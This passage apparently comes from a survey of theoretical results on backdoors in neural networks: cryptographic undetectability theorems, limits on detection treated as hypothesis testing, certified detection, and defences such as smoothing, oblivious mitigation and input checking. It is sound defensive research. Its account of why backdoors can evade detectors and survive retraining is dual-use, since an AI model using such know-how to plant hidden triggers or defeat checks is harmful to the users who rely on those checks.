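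Assuming sparse PCA is computationally hard, Choudhary and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Their standard of undetectability is slightly weaker because a detector's advantage must approach zero as the network gets wider but may do so slowly.

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues also covers deep networks, under three conditions:

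- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values to m.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

No detector, even with unlimited computing time, can achieve an advantage above roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 3,072 and m = 64, √(m/n) is about 14 percentage points. An efficient test achieves an advantage of about that order, so the limit is nearly exact.

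Unlike the stop-sign sticker, which changes the network's output, this backdoor has a key that lets its holder change any input while leaving the output almost the same. Nobody else can efficiently find two inputs with outputs anywhere near as close. Such a change normally doesn't count as a trigger under the full definition, because the predicted class stays the same. It could still do harm in a system that decides whether two inputs match. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use for the key, which is to prove who trained the network.

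| Theorem | Networks | Detector sees | Hardness assumption | Honest networks for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, general | Any | Answers only | One-way functions | Output of the same training procedure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | One hidden layer of random features | Everything | Lattice problems or sparse PCA | Same training, with genuine random numbers |
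| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, after obfuscation | Everything | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Obfuscated honest networks |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Everything | Sparse PCA | Random variations on one pre-trained network |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks meeting three conditions | Everything | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the key's advantage | Same training, with a genuine random first layer |

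### Why the choice of honest networks matters

A backdoor is undetectable only relative to the honest networks in the last column. Any backdoor would be undetectable if those networks all contained it too.

With the cosine networks, a user who specified the training algorithm and provided the data still could not tell whether the supplier had used genuine random numbers.

The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues assumes that the honest supplier also obfuscates its network. They argue that companies have good reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But if hardly any honest suppliers do, a bank could reasonably reject every obfuscated network despite the theorem.

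Nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary pre-trained weights, so Choudhary and colleagues had to construct their comparison from random variations on one clean network. They prove that, under a condition on the network's margins, every variation gives the same answers as the original. They argue that any sound detector must therefore classify them all as clean.

This follows if "clean" depends only on a network's outputs. But a practical detector could flag both the backdoored networks and the variations because their weights look different from those produced by normal training. Flagging the variations would be an error, but it would not affect a user who never encounters them.

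The experiments also fit the theorem imperfectly. The attack lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, while the comparison networks should be exactly as accurate as the original. Someone who knew the original accuracy could use 1,000 test images to detect an 8-point drop with an error rate below 5%. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow, but the theorem does not guarantee undetectability at the sizes tested. Three existing detectors did perform poorly, with an average advantage of 12 points.

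### Detection as a hypothesis test

Cryptographic theorems usually assume that the detector has limited computing time. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues instead ask what any detector could learn from the available data.

In this definition, clean labeled examples come from a distribution P₀. With probability 1/2, an attacker replaces a share q of the training set with examples from another distribution P_b. The detector receives the trained network and some additional clean examples, and must determine whether the attacker made the replacement. It achieves error α if it is wrong with probability at most α for *every* pair (P₀, P_b) in a given set.

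The task would be hopeless if P_b could be almost identical to P₀, so Pichler and colleagues require a *total variation distance* of at least 1 − β between them. This means that the two distributions assign some event probabilities at least 1 − β apart. When β = 0.001, the distributions barely overlap.

They then make the detector's task easier in three steps:

1. It receives the training set instead of only the network.
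2. It also knows P₀ exactly.
3. It also knows P_b exactly.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies even at step 2. If infinitely many different examples are possible and β is above zero, no detector can guarantee an error below 50%, which is no better than guessing. If only V different examples are possible, the training set must contain at least about √(βV ln(1/(2α))) examples.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all V possibilities, and the attacker's examples are spread evenly over an unknown subset containing a fraction β of them. Even if the whole training set comes from the attacker, it looks like a clean one until examples repeat. As in the birthday problem, repeats are rare until the number of examples approaches √(βV), so no detector can do well against every possible subset before then.

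These are the minimum sizes for α = 10% and β = 0.001:

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| Adult (census records) | 10²² | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10¹⁴ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10⁶ | About 60 |

The exception for very small sets of possible examples comes with its own theorem. A detector that has the training set and knows P₀ can achieve error α if

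α > 2V exp(−2Nq²(1 − β)²/V²),

where N is the number of training examples. With V = 10, q = 10% and the same α and β, about 26,500 examples are enough. For Iris, the formula requires more than 10¹⁵, so the two theorems leave a very wide gap.

The definition also does not require the backdoor to work. In the birthday example, the attacker's data could all be ordinary, correctly labeled images with no trigger. The theorem is therefore about detecting altered data, a broader task than finding networks that meet the full definition.

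In a small example from Pichler and colleagues, poisoning half of 150 training examples moved the classifier's decision boundary, but a standard statistical test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24). The attacker knew which statistic the detector would use, and a different statistic might have revealed the attack.

Pichler and colleagues show that for each detector there is an attack that defeats it, but the attack may depend on the detector. The cryptographic results are different in this respect, as Goldwasser and colleagues show that a single backdoor method defeats every efficient detector.

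### Detectors that know what to look for

A detector can still work if it is given some information about the attack. Suppose no poisoned example could ever occur in clean data, so β = 0. A detector given P₀ then needs only one poisoned example to detect the attack. If q is 1% and the training set has 1,000 examples, the chance that the set contains no poisoned examples is about 0.004%.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors need assumptions about the data or the attacker's strategy, and that designers should assume the attacker will adapt to the detector. They also criticise researchers for testing almost all defences only on backdoored networks, which leaves the false-alarm rate unknown.

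Certified detection relies on explicit assumptions. CBD, for example, is guaranteed to detect triggers that are small and robust enough, and with no outliers removed, its false-alarm rate averages at most about 6% if its assumptions hold. If a white-box undetectable backdoor always had a trigger within CBD's certified range, CBD would flag every backdoored network but on average at most about 6% of honest ones, and this advantage of at least about 94 percentage points would contradict undetectability. So either the trigger usually lies outside the certified range, or the honest networks violate the assumption behind the false-alarm limit.

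Methods that prove the absence of backdoors face a similar restriction. A sound method never approves a network with a backdoor of the kind it rules out. If such a backdoor is white-box undetectable, an efficient sound method must also almost never approve honest networks from the same training procedure, since otherwise one could use its approvals to tell the two apart. Goldwasser and colleagues draw the same conclusion about adversarial robustness. Even if a training algorithm produced only perfectly robust networks, a user might be unable to verify this efficiently from the network alone.

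### Protection without detection

A user can avoid the detection problem by checking how the supplier trained the network. The supplier can use cryptographic protocols to prove that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, but Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. This takes the supplier considerably more work than training alone, and it is much harder to apply when the user is also paying for the supplier's expertise in choosing the algorithm.

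Retraining a suspect network does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for every neural network, there is another of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of retraining with gradient descent.

They also analyse smoothing at test time, in which the user averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of the input. For any network with outputs between −1 and 1, even a maliciously designed one, and normal noise of standard deviation σ, a trigger of ℓ2 size 0.1σ can change the average by at most 0.08. The averaged output stays accurate only if the true labelling function and the input distribution are smooth, and more noise reduces accuracy further. The method gives no protection against triggers much larger than σ, so an attacker who knows σ can design the backdoor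 to use one.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use structure in the true labels to remove backdoors without detecting them. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, and the true label says whether an unknown selection of positions contains an odd number of ones. The suspect network is wrong on at most 1% of random inputs, but the attacker may have chosen which ones. The user can still label any input x reliably:

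1. Draw a random string u, and make a second string by flipping the bits of x wherever u has a one.
2. Ask the network to label both strings. Each string on its own is completely random, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 1%.
3. Answer "odd" if the two labels differ and "even" if they agree. This is correct with probability at least 98%.
4. Repeat with new random strings and take a majority vote.

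The attacker's trigger in x has no effect because the method never runs the network on x itself. The paper calls this kind of method *local mitigation*, and gives versions for true labels close to a linear or polynomial function. Its *global mitigation* produces a new classifier without the backdoors, if the true labels are close to a function largely described by a few simple periodic patterns. Neither needs access to the network's weights. Nobody knows of comparable structure in the labels of photographs, so these theorems do not yet apply to ordinary image classifiers.

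A user can also check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, models this as a game. The attacker must alter a function at a randomly drawn trigger and almost nowhere else, and the defender must tell a triggered input from a random one. A class of functions is *defendable* if some defender can do this with high probability, whatever the attacker does.

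If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence exists. Suppose the altered function differs from the original on at most one input in a million:

1. The defender labels 10,000 random inputs with the function it received. The chance that the alteration affects any of these labels is at most 1%.
2. The defender trains a new classifier on them. Suppose its error rate is 1%.
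3. The defender raises an alarm if the new classifier and the received function disagree on the incoming input.

The trigger is random, so the new classifier almost always gives the original answer on it and disagrees with the altered function. The defence detects at least 98% of triggers and wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary inputs.

With unlimited computing time, a defence exists roughly when the altered share of inputs is well below 1 divided by the VC dimension of the function class. With limited time, some classes, such as small decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence works for the class of functions that reasonably small circuits can compute.
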